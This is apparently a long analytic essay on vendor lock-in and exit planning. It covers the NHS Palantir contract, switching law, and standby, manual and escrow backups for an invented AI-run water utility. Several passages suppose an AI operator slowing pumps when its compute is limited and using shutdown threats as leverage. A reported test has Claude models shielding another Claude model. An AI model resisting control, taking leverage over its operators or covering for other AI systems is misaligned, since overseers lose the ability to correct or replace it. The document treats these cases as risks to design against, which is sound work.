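A buyer could instead sign short contracts and invite new bids each time. Williamson examined this idea in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), using the cable television franchise in Oakland, California. The city invited bids in 1970 and gave the franchise to Focus Cable, which offered the lowest monthly price for basic service, $1.70 against rival bids of $3.48 and $5.95. Construction went slowly and cost more than Focus had expected, and fewer households subscribed. Focus asked for easier terms. The city could have enforced the contract or looked for another operator, but it renegotiated and accepted a less ambitious system than Focus had promised.

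Williamson argued that an incumbent has an advantage when its franchise comes up for renewal. Its staff know the system, and a rival would have to buy the old equipment at a price that the two firms could dispute for years. City officials also want to avoid the disruption and blame that could come with replacing the incumbent.

Oakland supports this argument only indirectly, because the renegotiation came a few years into the first term, not at renewal. It is also one city, and Focus may have made an honest mistake in its bid. But the economist Mark Zupan later found that cities replaced the incumbent in seven of 3,516 American cable franchise renewals. Some of the cities that kept their operator were presumably satisfied with it, so the count doesn't measure lock-in, but it suggests that a franchise holder has little to fear from rebidding.

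Something similar may have happened recently in Britain's electricity system. In *One end date is not an exit*, europeanpowell relays a report that the grid operator gave Palantir, the company behind Maven, a contract without a competition. The operator reportedly said it couldn't hold one because its critical processes relied too heavily on Palantir's software. If so, it skipped the competition because of the same dependence that a competition should have limited. The account is third-hand, though, and doesn't cover how long a replacement would have taken.

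### The NHS break clause

A break clause lets a buyer leave a contract on a set date without paying damages. England's National Health Service (NHS) recently tested one in public with its Federated Data Platform, which is built on Palantir's Foundry software. The platform connects data that hospitals hold in separate systems, so that staff can schedule operations, manage beds and plan services. People decide what to do with the results, so the platform is closer to an advisory system than to one that runs pumps.

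NHS England's contract with Palantir for the Federated Data Platform began in March 2024 and can last seven years, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. NHS England committed to the first three years. It could then extend the contract by two years, and after that by one year twice. The choice not to extend in March 2027 is commonly called the "break clause", according to Powell (2026) in the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* NHS England had until December 2026 to tell Palantir if it was leaving.

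On paper, the contract protects the NHS well. According to NHS England, the NHS can export its data at any time, the contract has terms for moving data and services to another supplier, and patient records stay in the hospitals' own systems. The NHS owns the data model it commissioned for the platform and the products its staff built. The contract also includes step-in rights for extreme events. But Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, so a new supplier would have to use different software and rebuild whatever the NHS built on Foundry's features.

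Two parliamentary committees wanted the government to leave Palantir. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) describes the public sector as dependent on a few large suppliers, including Palantir, and finds the government "worryingly comfortable with this". The committee also asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The Health and Social Care Committee asked whether the department could appoint a new contractor by March 2027, as Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* reports.

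Louis Mosley, Palantir's executive vice-chair in the UK, said that using the break clause to exit the contract early would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026).

According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, health minister James Frith had warned MPs by September that "normal government procurement processes" made a replacement by March unlikely. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a government review then concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive.

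On 16 November Frith told Parliament that the contract would continue until March 2029. The government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and did not say whether Palantir may bid again. A Palantir spokesperson called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that the company told AFP it was proud of helping to deliver more operations and speed up discharges.

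The clause was so weak because replacing the supplier would have taken so long. To choose a new supplier by March 2027 through an 18-month process, the government would have had to start around September 2025, halfway through the initial term. Moving the hospitals would have taken more time. By the autumn of 2026 the government still had the legal right to leave, but it had waited too long to replace the supplier in time.

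The same thing could happen again. If the new process starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will end in January 2029, which leaves about two months to move everyone. If it starts after September 2027, it will end after the contract does. The original terms allow two more one-year extensions, so a late start would put ministers under pressure to use one.

Campaigners dispute that the government had no choice. Writing for the legal campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) argues in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have told Palantir in November that its contract was ending. According to europeanpowell, Foxglove also says that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after the contract ends. A ministerial answer published by UK Parliament confirms that Schedule 8.5 sets out an exit process to follow if the contract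 ends, but doesn't say how long that process would last.

If Foxglove is right about the 24 months, the government could have used the break clause in March 2027 and still had Palantir's help until March 2029, when the extended contract ends. The choice would then have depended more on price and commitment than on continuity of care. Bridging support might cost more per month, or cover less new work, than an ordinary extension. But an incumbent with a fixed departure date has less reason to expect the buyer to give up and stay.

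Some hospitals would also find it much harder to leave than others. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Palantir* (2026), 168 NHS trusts had signed up. But The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* reports a claim that 52 of the 139 trusts officially "live" in June did not use any applications. Those 52 could presumably leave without much trouble. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, plans to publish a report on the platform this winter that may show how much leaving would disrupt the others.

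None of this is hold-up, because Palantir is not known to have asked for a higher price or threatened the service. It isn't clearly lock-in either, since the government may value the platform more than its critics do. Palantir points to another contract as evidence that its customers can leave. In 2022 it built the system behind Homes for Ukraine, the British scheme for housing refugees, in nine days and at first for free. The government later paid £4.5 million and then £5.5 million to keep it, and had its own replacement running by September 2025, according to Tech Trenches. Palantir says this proves there was no lock-in. The government did get out, but that took about three and a half years, and it paid to renew in the meantime because leaving looked riskier.

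### What the law requires

The European Union's Data Act has the most direct rules on switching. Since 12 September 2025, they have applied to providers of cloud and similar data processing services with customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A provider can require at most two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. It must then normally complete the transition within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. During the transition, it must give reasonable help and keep the service running.

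For the water utility, the most valuable provision is probably the customer's right to extend the transition once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate. An extension would require the old provider to keep working through the fifteen months needed to replace it.

Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge no more for switching than the switch costs it, and from that date it may charge nothing. These limits cover fees for moving data out but not penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a provider can recover some of the lost fees by setting a larger penalty. The saving is also small compared with the costs of retraining, certification and new connectors, which stay the same. If switching charges made up 1 million of the utility's 24 million, abolishing them would lower the ceiling from 4 million to about 3.8 million a year.

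The Data Act also has important exceptions. A provider does not have to hand over data that would reveal its trade secrets, and a model's weights probably count as such data. Services built largely for one customer are exempt from some of the duties, including the ban on switching charges, although these services are the most likely to lock a customer in. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider exemption for customised services, other than basic computing infrastructure, under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. A utility with such a contract would lose much of its protection. The switching rules also would not help a customer in Cursor's position, whose supplier is the one leaving.

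The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Before signing a contract with an outside technology supplier for a critical function, a firm must consider how easily it could replace the supplier. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service. The firm must also keep a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and identify alternatives.

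DORA puts most of these duties on the buyer. This is sensible because the buyer knows how it uses the system and will suffer if the plan fails. The NHS had contract terms for leaving, but testing an exit plan as DORA requires might have revealed by 2025 that the procurement alone needed 18 months. European supervisors also oversee suppliers they have designated as critical, and they named 19 in November 2025. However, DORA does not cover water utilities, and an examiner can accept a written plan even if no one has moved a real workload to test it.

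American federal rules are softer. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, directs agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. It applies to purchases that agencies began from about October of that year. Under it, agencies should ask for data and model portability, transfer of knowledge to their own staff, and clear pricing and licence terms. The memorandum binds only the agencies, so a supplier has to provide these things only if the contract requires them. It doesn't cover national security systems, which would have excluded much of the Pentagon's classified use of Claude. A private or municipal water utility can't rely on the memorandum in court, though it can follow the same advice.

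### When suing the provider is not enough

All these terms and laws depend on someone who can be sued or fined and who would rather comply than pay. Most providers fit that description, but an AI operator that acts against its provider's wishes does not.

If the AI operator slowed the pumps whenever engineers limited its computing power, and the provider could not quickly correct it, the utility could still claim damages. The prospect of paying them gives the provider a good reason to test and supervise its systems beforehand. But the AI operator would lose nothing when the provider paid the 10 million penalty. The penalty might even give the operator more leverage, because the operator could cost the provider that amount by stopping the pumps.

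Exit terms would have similar problems. The successor would have to rely on maintenance records the AI operator wrote, and the operator might keep running the plant for the fifteen months that a replacement takes. To remove the operator sooner, the utility would need another way to run the pumps.

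## Redundancy and interoperability

To get rid of an AI operator quickly, the water utility needs redundancy, which is another way to run the service. It also needs interoperability, which is the ability to connect that alternative without rebuilding the plant. With only one of these, the utility may still be locked in.

Suppose the utility licenses a rival's AI operator and keeps it on a server as a spare. If the pump controllers accept commands only in the present provider's format, the spare can't run anything until engineers rewrite the connectors and an assessor approves the result. Leaving the present provider therefore still costs 24 million and takes fifteen months.

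Now suppose the utility has no spare system but replaces its custom connectors with ones that follow a published standard. This cuts the switching cost by 6 million, to 18 million, and removes three months of data and software work. Any supplier could connect, but no assessor has approved another system for this site, so certification and physical changeover still take twelve months. The provider has to give only six months' notice, so staff would have to run the plant by hand for the other six, at an extra 3 million a month. Leaving would therefore cost 18 + 18 = 36 million, and the provider could demand up to 6 million a year. This is still a large sum, though less than the 8.5 million possible with custom connectors.

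### Kinds of backup

A live second operator runs part of the plant every day. A warm standby receives the same sensor readings as the main system and works out what it would do, but sends no commands until someone switches it on. A cold backup is a stored copy of the software, connectors and records, which engineers would have to install before it could run. In manual operation, staff set the pumps themselves. The utility is invented, and so are the costs and times below.

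| Backup | Cost per year | Time to take over | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live second operator | 3 million | Minutes | It already runs three of twelve districts |
| Warm standby | 1.5 million | About an hour | Daily comparison of its proposed commands with the real ones, plus drills |
| Cold backup | 0.3 million | Four weeks | A trial installation, if anyone has done one |
| Manual operation | 0.8 million for regular practice | Hours with practice, 20 days without | Drills |

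The live operator has the best evidence of its ability, though running three districts well doesn't prove that it could run all twelve. Two systems can also work against each other where their districts share a main.

With a warm standby, operators have to guess more about how its decisions would have turned out. If it would have started a pump at five in the morning and the main system waited until six, nobody finds out whether the earlier start would have overfilled a tank. A cold backup goes out of date, since a copy from three years ago has no record of the pumps that engineers have replaced since. In this example, starting the cold backup also takes longer than starting manual operation, so it would not shorten a sudden stoppage.

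### What a standby is worth

In the invented example, the warm standby cuts the switching cost from 24 million to 6 million, because its supplier has already connected it and an assessor has approved it. The remaining 6 million would pay for making it the permanent operator. At an even split, the provider's surcharge falls from 2 million a year to 0.5 million. This saves the utility 1.5 million a year, but the standby costs the same amount, so the utility only breaks even.

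The standby is worth more if the provider could stop without notice. The 20-day stoppage raised the cost of leaving to 34 million and the surcharge to about 2.8 million a year. A standby that takes over in an hour removes the 10 million stoppage loss and again lowers the surcharge to 0.5 million, so the utility gains about 0.8 million a year after paying for the standby. If the utility would otherwise face nine months of manual operation, which raised the cost of leaving to 51 million and the surcharge to 4.25 million, it gains 2.25 million a year.

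If the standby lowers the cost of leaving by Δ and costs *c* a year, the utility's yearly gain is:

βΔ/*T* − *c*

In the base case Δ is 18 million, so the standby pays for itself only if the provider's bargaining share β is above one half. A utility that negotiates badly therefore has more reason to buy a standby.

These figures assume that the standby's supplier does much of the connecting and testing at its own expense, in the hope of winning the main contract. If the utility had to pay the full 18 million for that work, the standby would cost at least 3 million a year. It would then lose money in the base case and the sudden-stop case, and would be worth its cost only if it replaced the nine months of manual operation.

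The two sides together are worse off even when the utility breaks even. The provider loses 9 million in surcharges over six years, and the utility spends the same amount on a system it may never use. Klein and colleagues expected this kind of waste.

But a standby can also make useful investments worthwhile. The utility turned down the 9 million valve controls because leaving the provider would have meant giving up 15 million in savings. If the controls also work with the standby, the utility keeps those savings whichever system it uses. It would then buy the controls and gain a net 6 million over six years, or 1 million a year on top of the lower surcharge. This gain depends on interoperability, since a standby can't use controls that respond only to the main system.

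The protection lasts only as long as the utility keeps two suppliers. If it moves to the standby and drops the old operator, the new provider has no rival on site, and switching costs start to rise again.

### Why a supplier might invite a rival

A provider will usually resist a standby once its customer is locked in, but it may want a rival while it is still looking for customers. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that a firm with a monopoly over a new product can earn more by committing to later competition if buyers face large setup costs.

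Suppose a town must spend 20 million on connections and training before it can use a new AI operator. The service is worth 15 million a year to the town for six years and costs the provider 10 million a year, so the deal would create a net gain of 6 × (15 − 10) − 20 = 10 million. But once the town has spent the 20 million, a sole provider can charge the full 15 million a year, which leaves the town 20 million worse off than if it had never signed. The town foresees this and refuses the deal, so the provider earns nothing.

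If the provider first grants a rival an irrevocable license to its software, competition will keep the yearly fee near 10 million. The town then expects to gain 10 million from signing, and the provider can charge nearly that much as a joining fee. Licensing the rival therefore earns the provider almost 10 million.

When setup costs are small, the provider doesn't need a rival, because it can offset them with a lower first-year fee. If the town spent 4 million on setup, the provider could charge 11 million in the first year and 15 million a year afterwards. The town would break even, and the provider would cover its costs every year. If setup cost 20 million, the provider would have to pay the town 5 million in the first year instead of charging a fee. Farrell and Gallini found that a monopolist can typically earn as much without a commitment when setup costs are small.

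Second sourcing may also change how the first supplier behaves. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* weighs the benefit to the buyer of having the option of a cheaper supplier later against the incumbent's lower expected profit, which affects the incumbent's decisions from the start. For example, a provider that expects a competitor in year three might build a smaller server room in year one.

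An AI company could use this strategy by letting a rival host and adapt its model. The licence would have to cover future updates, or the rival's system would soon be obsolete. Having two suppliers would protect the town from a high fee but not from a flaw in the model, since both would run the same one.

### When the backup fails too

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables a system and its backup together. Suppose two AI operators each fail on one day in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one day in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, they fail together on about one day in 1,000.

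Two vendors can have much in common that they don't disclose to the buyer. They may have adapted the same base model to waterworks, rented servers from the same cloud company, or trained their models on the same manuals. If both had built on Claude Fable 5, the government order of June 2026 would have stopped both on the same evening.

Shared dependence can remove most of the standby's value. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a sudden stop would also disable the standby. The expected cost of leaving is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 34 = 14.4 million, and the surcharge is 1.2 million a year. The utility's gain from the standby falls from about 0.8 million to about 0.1 million a year.

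Whether a standby model needs to differ from the main one depends on the risk the utility is guarding against. If the risk is that the provider will threaten to stop service over the fee, a standby that makes the same mistakes about frozen valves is still useful, as long as its owner, servers and licences are separate. If the risk is bad decisions, a separately owned standby helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

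*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The questions came from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

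Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, after allowing for the other factors the researchers measured. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A utility that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than it expects.

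Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the AI company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer who relied on the brand names would have counted them as two separate systems.

The gap between 60% and 33% probably overstates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may both fall for the same trick question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) extends this objection, showing that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically depending on how independence is defined and which models and questions are chosen.

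*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses part of that objection. The study tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. To try to predict which pairs would fail together, Tieman and Markou compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, much as a computer compresses a file. If two models' answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers alone, the models share patterns of writing. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the answers to correct for how often each character appeared.

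Pairs of models that differed more on the compression measure had fewer failures in common. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might halve the excess agreement, but it wouldn't eliminate it. Grouping pairs by a simpler comparison of what their answers meant made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. The compression measure is a fairly weak predictor, with an average rank correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, and the study did not test models running pumps.

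*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures are less persuasive than they look, because some correlation is unavoidable when models forecast the same events. If two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated even if they had nothing else in common. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.

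Backups that share some weaknesses can still be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of AI-written software reduced the average number of failures by two-thirds, from about 387 to 131. It also describes work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts.

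Even very different models share the inputs the utility gives them. If an engineer enters the wrong limit for chlorine, both AI operators will dose to it, and a faulty pressure gauge will mislead both. A simple controller that follows fixed pump schedules, or a trained person with a hand-held gauge, may be a better check on an AI operator than a second AI operator.

### Whether both operators might exploit the utility

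Two providers might raise their prices together. The utility could then escape only by switching to a third supplier at a cost of 24 million, and the ceiling on the surcharge would return to 4 million a year. But the standby's supplier would have a strong reason to undercut. If the main provider charged 14 million a year, the standby's supplier could offer 12.9 million. Over six years, the utility would save 6.6 million, which exceeds the 6 million cost of switching, and the supplier would earn 17.4 million if its own costs were 10 million a year. The supplier might hold back if the two companies served dozens of utilities between them, since undercutting at one could start a price war at the rest.

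The AI operators could fail the utility without any agreement between them. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. A standby that reviews the main system's 2,500 yearly pump inspections might likewise approve the 250 needless ones because it would have ordered them too.

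Deliberate protection of another AI system would be more worrying, but there is little evidence of it between systems from different companies. In the labelling test by Lynch and colleagues, the Claude models shielded another Claude model far more often than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore do more to prevent favouritism than shared mistakes. We can't tell from this test how two systems at a waterworks would treat each other's padded repair bills.

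The utility could test its standby by mixing records of 50 needless inspections with records of 500 genuine ones and having the standby look for the needless ones. It would run the test twice, attributing the records first to the main AI operator and then to a human contractor. If the standby found 45 of the needless inspections attributed to the contractor but only 20 of those attributed to the AI operator, it would be treating the AI operator more leniently. If it missed the same 30 both times, the misses would more likely come from a blind spot it shares with the AI operator.

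### What agent standards carry across

Open standards for AI agents can make it easier to connect an alternative AI operator. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how an agent uses tools and data. The utility could offer one tool that reads the pressure in a district and another that sets a pump's speed, and any AI operator that supports MCP could use both.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol no longer relies on a continuing session between agent and tool, so each request carries the information needed to handle it. If a tool has to keep information between requests, it can give the agent a reference to send back with the next one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A utility that runs these tools itself can store that information on its own server. If the server records which valves are shut for repair, a new AI operator can look them up.

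Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the protocol's four basic objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task tracks a job and its history, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is the result. The AI operator could use A2A to ask a contractor's agent to inspect pump 12. If the contractor closed, the operator could send the same request to another contractor's agent.

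A2A lets agents work together without revealing their tools, memory, models or internal plans. This makes it easier for companies to connect their agents without giving away secrets. But A2A does little for a utility that wants to replace an agent and keep what that agent has learned.

| What has to move | What the standards provide | What the utility still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and commands | A common way to call tools, through MCP | Connect old controllers and set safety limits |
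| Jobs given to other agents | Task histories and results, through A2A | Reconstruct the reasons behind them |
| Written instructions | AGENTS.md, a common format for instructions to agents | Check that the new system follows them in the same way |
| Memory | A route to records that the utility keeps itself | Recover whatever only the old provider holds |
| Tuned behaviour | Nothing | Tune and test the new system |
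| Certification | Nothing | Have an assessor approve the new system on this site |

The missing items don't appear to be coming soon. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 prioritises messaging, transport, agent identity and security, better tool handling, and software development kits. None of these would move an operator's memory or tuned behaviour to another supplier, or get the new system certified.

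Standards also change. MCP's policy now requires at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed, but the utility's replacement project takes fifteen months. In A2A, an agent that supports only version 0.3 gets an error when it calls one that supports only version 1.0. Engineers would have to update a standby for every such change, and they could easily miss one if the standby is a cold backup.

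The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month and that more than 150 organisations back A2A. These figures measure how widely the standards are used, not how easily a company could switch models. A company can connect many tools through MCP and still depend completely on the one model that can use them.

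### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation is the only backup in the comparison that needs no AI model, but staff have to keep practicing it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies, recommends training staff to check an AI system's output by other means, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, an engineer may be able to hear that a pump is running dry even if the AI system doesn't report it.

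The guidance also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Following this advice would make switching easier too. If fixed controllers enforce the pressure and chlorine limits, those limits apply regardless of what sends the commands, so an assessor has less to re-examine when the AI operator changes.

Staff could keep their skills by running one or two districts themselves all year. This would probably cost more than leaving everything to the AI operator, but it might lower the provider's price. *Strategic bi-sourcing* (Beladi and Mukherjee, 2008) shows in a theoretical model that a manufacturer can profit by making some of an input itself, even when an outside supplier makes it more cheaply, because in-house production lowers the supplier's price. A utility would get the same benefit only if its provider believed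 that staff could take over the remaining districts.

### The switchover drill

Until someone has switched off the main system, a utility has only the supplier's word that its backup works. One precedent for testing this is NERC's *Standard EOP-008-1*, a rule for control centres on the North American electricity grid. It required primary and backup systems that don't depend on each other, and a documented annual test that showed how long the changeover took and ran the backup for at least two continuous hours. FERC, the American energy regulator, has since approved a later version.

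A two-hour drill would be a poor test of a waterworks, because full reservoirs could supply customers for that long with every pump off. A better drill would last at least 24 hours, to cover the morning and evening peaks in demand. The utility would start with one district and extend the drill to the whole plant once that worked.

On a day the shift staff don't know in advance, an auditor blocks the main AI operator's commands at the pump controllers, because asking it to stop would test only whether it obeys. The auditor also cuts the links between the main operator and the standby, so that the main operator can't help. Once the standby is in control, the auditor simulates a failed sensor and a burst main. Staff then run the plant by hand for one shift before returning it to the main operator. The return also needs watching, because the main operator's records are now a day out of date.

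The utility should decide what counts as passing before the drill starts. In the invented example, it might require that:

- the standby has full control within an hour;
- pressure and water quality stay within legal limits in every district;
- the ordinary shift does the work, without specialists brought in for the day;
- nobody needs data, passwords or advice from the main provider;
- the main system resumes with a complete record of what happened while it was off.

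Missing any of these should count as failure, even if no customer noticed. If the standby needs three days to take control, for instance, the utility has to add 1.5 million of the stoppage loss back into its calculations.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a standby is reliable. A standby that fails 39% of the time would still pass all six yearly drills about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To have the same chance of passing every monthly drill over those six years, a standby could fail only about 4% of the time (0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05). Both calculations treat the drills as independent tests of an unchanged system. The utility should hold another drill after each major update to either AI operator, because the update makes earlier results less informative.

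The utility should also show its provider the results when the backup passes a test. The provider bases its demands on what it thinks leaving would cost the utility, so a backup it doesn't know about won't lower the fee.

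## Escrowed control

Escrowed control would let the water utility keep its current AI operator and replace the company behind it, whereas a standby gives the utility a second system to run. The provider places the means to run the AI operator with a custodian, a third party that passes them to the utility if agreed events occur. The utility also needs a step-in right, a contractual or legal right to take over operation in those events, because having a copy of the software doesn't give the utility permission to use it.

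### What a provider can deposit

Companies have deposited source code with custodians for decades, and some custodians now advertise the same service for AI. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) lists what a provider can deposit, including model weights, training settings and root-level logins for its cloud accounts. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* adds prompts and the workflows that connect a model to other systems.

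| Deposit | What the utility could do with it | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Repair or change the programs around the model | The model itself |
| Model weights | Run the model on other servers, or train it further | Servers and connectors to the pumps |
| Configuration | Restore the prompts, connectors and limits used at this plant | A model that responds to them in the same way |
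| Operating data | Check the provider's account of the plant, and test a successor | Anything that can run the pumps |
| Administrator credentials | Shut the provider out and run the system where it already runs | Servers, if the cloud company closes the account |

If service stopped suddenly, only the credentials would work fast enough, because the deposited code and weights would take as long to start as a cold backup.

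Many providers have no weights to deposit. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* describes suppliers of AI agents that buy access to another company's model on standard terms they can't negotiate. Escode suggests depositing the access keys in such cases, but a key is useless once the model's owner has withdrawn the model. Codekeeper promises in *AI escrow* to preserve the prompts, agents and workflows instead. The utility would then have to adapt them to a different model, which is much of the work it hoped to avoid.

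### From deposit to return

As with other contract terms, the utility should ask for escrow before it connects any pumps, and Codekeeper gives its customers the same advice.

The provider first uploads everything on the agreed list. A program then copies any changes to the custodian so that the deposit matches the system in use. Codekeeper's service does this daily.

Next, the custodian verifies the deposit. Codekeeper's basic check looks for missing or damaged files. In its most thorough check, engineers try to rebuild the system in an isolated environment and run it. Escode quotes £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification, plus £750 to £1,250 for setup and £1,400 to £1,850 a year. A test that has to run a large model would probably cost much more.

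When a trigger event occurs, such as the provider's insolvency, the utility asks the custodian to release the escrowed materials. The custodian notifies the provider, allows time for an objection, and then hands them over. The utility's engineers then change every password, block the provider's commands at the pump controllers, and restart the system under their own control.

In the last step, the utility returns the system to the original provider once it has fixed the problems, passes it to a new provider, or retires it. This step is implicit in standard terms, since the release doesn't transfer ownership and, according to Escode, usually allows the customer only to support its own operations. The utility must then delete its copies and change the passwords again.

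If the utility in the invented example could run the released system for 1 million a month more than the old fee, escrow would reduce the cost of the nine uncovered months from 27 million to 9 million. The total cost of leaving would fall from 51 million to 33 million, and the most the provider could demand would fall from 8.5 million to 5.5 million a year. The 24 million switching cost would remain, because the utility can't run the software indefinitely without its maker's updates.

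This assumes that the deposit works. Codekeeper warns that a deposit can pass a file check and still fail, for example because the training data refer to something outside the deposit. If the deposit has a 30% chance of failing, leaving costs 0.7 × 33 + 0.3 × 51 = 38.4 million on average, and the ceiling is 6.4 million a year. Cutting the chance of failure to 5% lowers the ceiling to 5.65 million. Even an expensive rebuild test would cost little compared with that 0.75 million a year difference, and the utility could make it part of the yearly switchover drill.

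### Failed providers and exploitative ones

Escrow works best when a provider has gone out of business. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched an AI chatbot called Ed. By July its maker, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff, and the chatbot was offline, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* A custodian can confirm an event like that from a court filing or a server that has stopped responding, and few people are left to object.

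A provider that exploits its position is still solvent, still runs the pumps and can afford lawyers. Codekeeper suggests negotiating extra triggers for this case, including price rises above a set threshold, a sustained fall in performance, and retiring a model without giving the customer enough time to adapt. A fixed price threshold is easy to check, but the provider can easily keep its increases below it. A trigger for "unreasonable" increases would catch more cases, but the two sides could argue for months over whether a fee of 12 million reflected higher costs.

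Suppose the provider gives six months' notice and disputes the release for eight months. Staff run the plant by hand for two months at an extra 3 million a month, and the released system covers the other seven at an extra 1 million a month. Leaving then costs 24 + 6 + 7 = 37 million, so the ceiling rises from 5.5 million to about 6.2 million a year. If the dispute lasts all fifteen months, the escrow is worth nothing. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, which argues for escrow, attributes most continuity failures to delay, including delay while lawyers argue.

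The utility could avoid the argument with a right to take over at any time in return for compensation. But if the provider has built a server room for this one customer and the compensation doesn't cover it, the utility could threaten a takeover to push the fee below cost.

A better compromise may be for the contract to release credentials and operating data within a day and leave compensation until later, but keep the weights locked until an arbitrator has ruled. The weights should stay locked longer because nobody can recall copies of them, whereas the provider can change the credentials if the arbitrator later finds that the utility had no right to them.

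### Special administration

Governments have faced the same difficulty with water, energy and railways, and some have legal powers to take over a service without the operator's consent. In England, the government and the water regulator, Ofwat, can ask the High Court to appoint an administrator to run a water company that is insolvent or fails in its basic functions. The administrator keeps the service going while the company is restructured or sold.

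Nobody has yet used this power on an English water company. Eastern Eye's *Andy Burnham wanted to seize Thames Water* reported in August 2026 that Thames Water would have been the first. The closest precedent is Bulb, an energy supplier with 1.5 million customers, which went into special administration under a similar law in November 2021.

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023), the court appointed three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo, who ran Bulb for 13 months until Octopus Energy took over its customers. Most of Bulb's staff stayed at first, though resignations later became a worry. The auditors found no sign that any customer had been disconnected.

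The administrators controlled Bulb but not its suppliers. Six days before they took over, Macquarie, which supplied Bulb's wholesale energy, warned that it would have to cancel Bulb's advance purchases if Bulb entered administration. Macquarie then agreed to continue if the government covered the risk, and received a £510 million letter of credit. A utility that took over its AI operator might have to give the operator's cloud provider a similar guarantee.

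The National Audit Office put the gross public funding at £3.02 billion. That covered £1.09 billion for running Bulb, £1.22 billion for transferring its customers, and £0.71 billion for their energy over the following winter. Advisers' fees came to £52.7 million, or about £35 per customer. The buyer, Octopus Energy, says that it made the final repayment in September 2024 and that the government earned a profit of £1.5 billion, but it has an interest in presenting the deal favourably.

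Some of the good result was luck. The government had Bulb buy most of its energy one day ahead, against the energy regulator's advice to buy at least part of it earlier. This saved about £241 million because of how prices moved, but it could have lost money. Ending the administration was harder than starting it. The sale advisers approached 77 possible buyers, but only Octopus made a final bid, and the sale closed eight months late.

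Bulb was insolvent, so nobody had to prove that it was badly run. Thames Water shows how much harder it is to act on poor performance. *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), from the House of Commons environment committee (EFRA), finds that insolvency appears to be the only credible trigger. The law on poor performance is so vague that relying on it alone risks a legal battle. Emma Hardy, the water minister, said any case would need "a robust and compelling body of evidence", according to Eastern Eye. *Thames Water* (2026), from the campaign group Good Law Project, accuses ministers of getting the law wrong.

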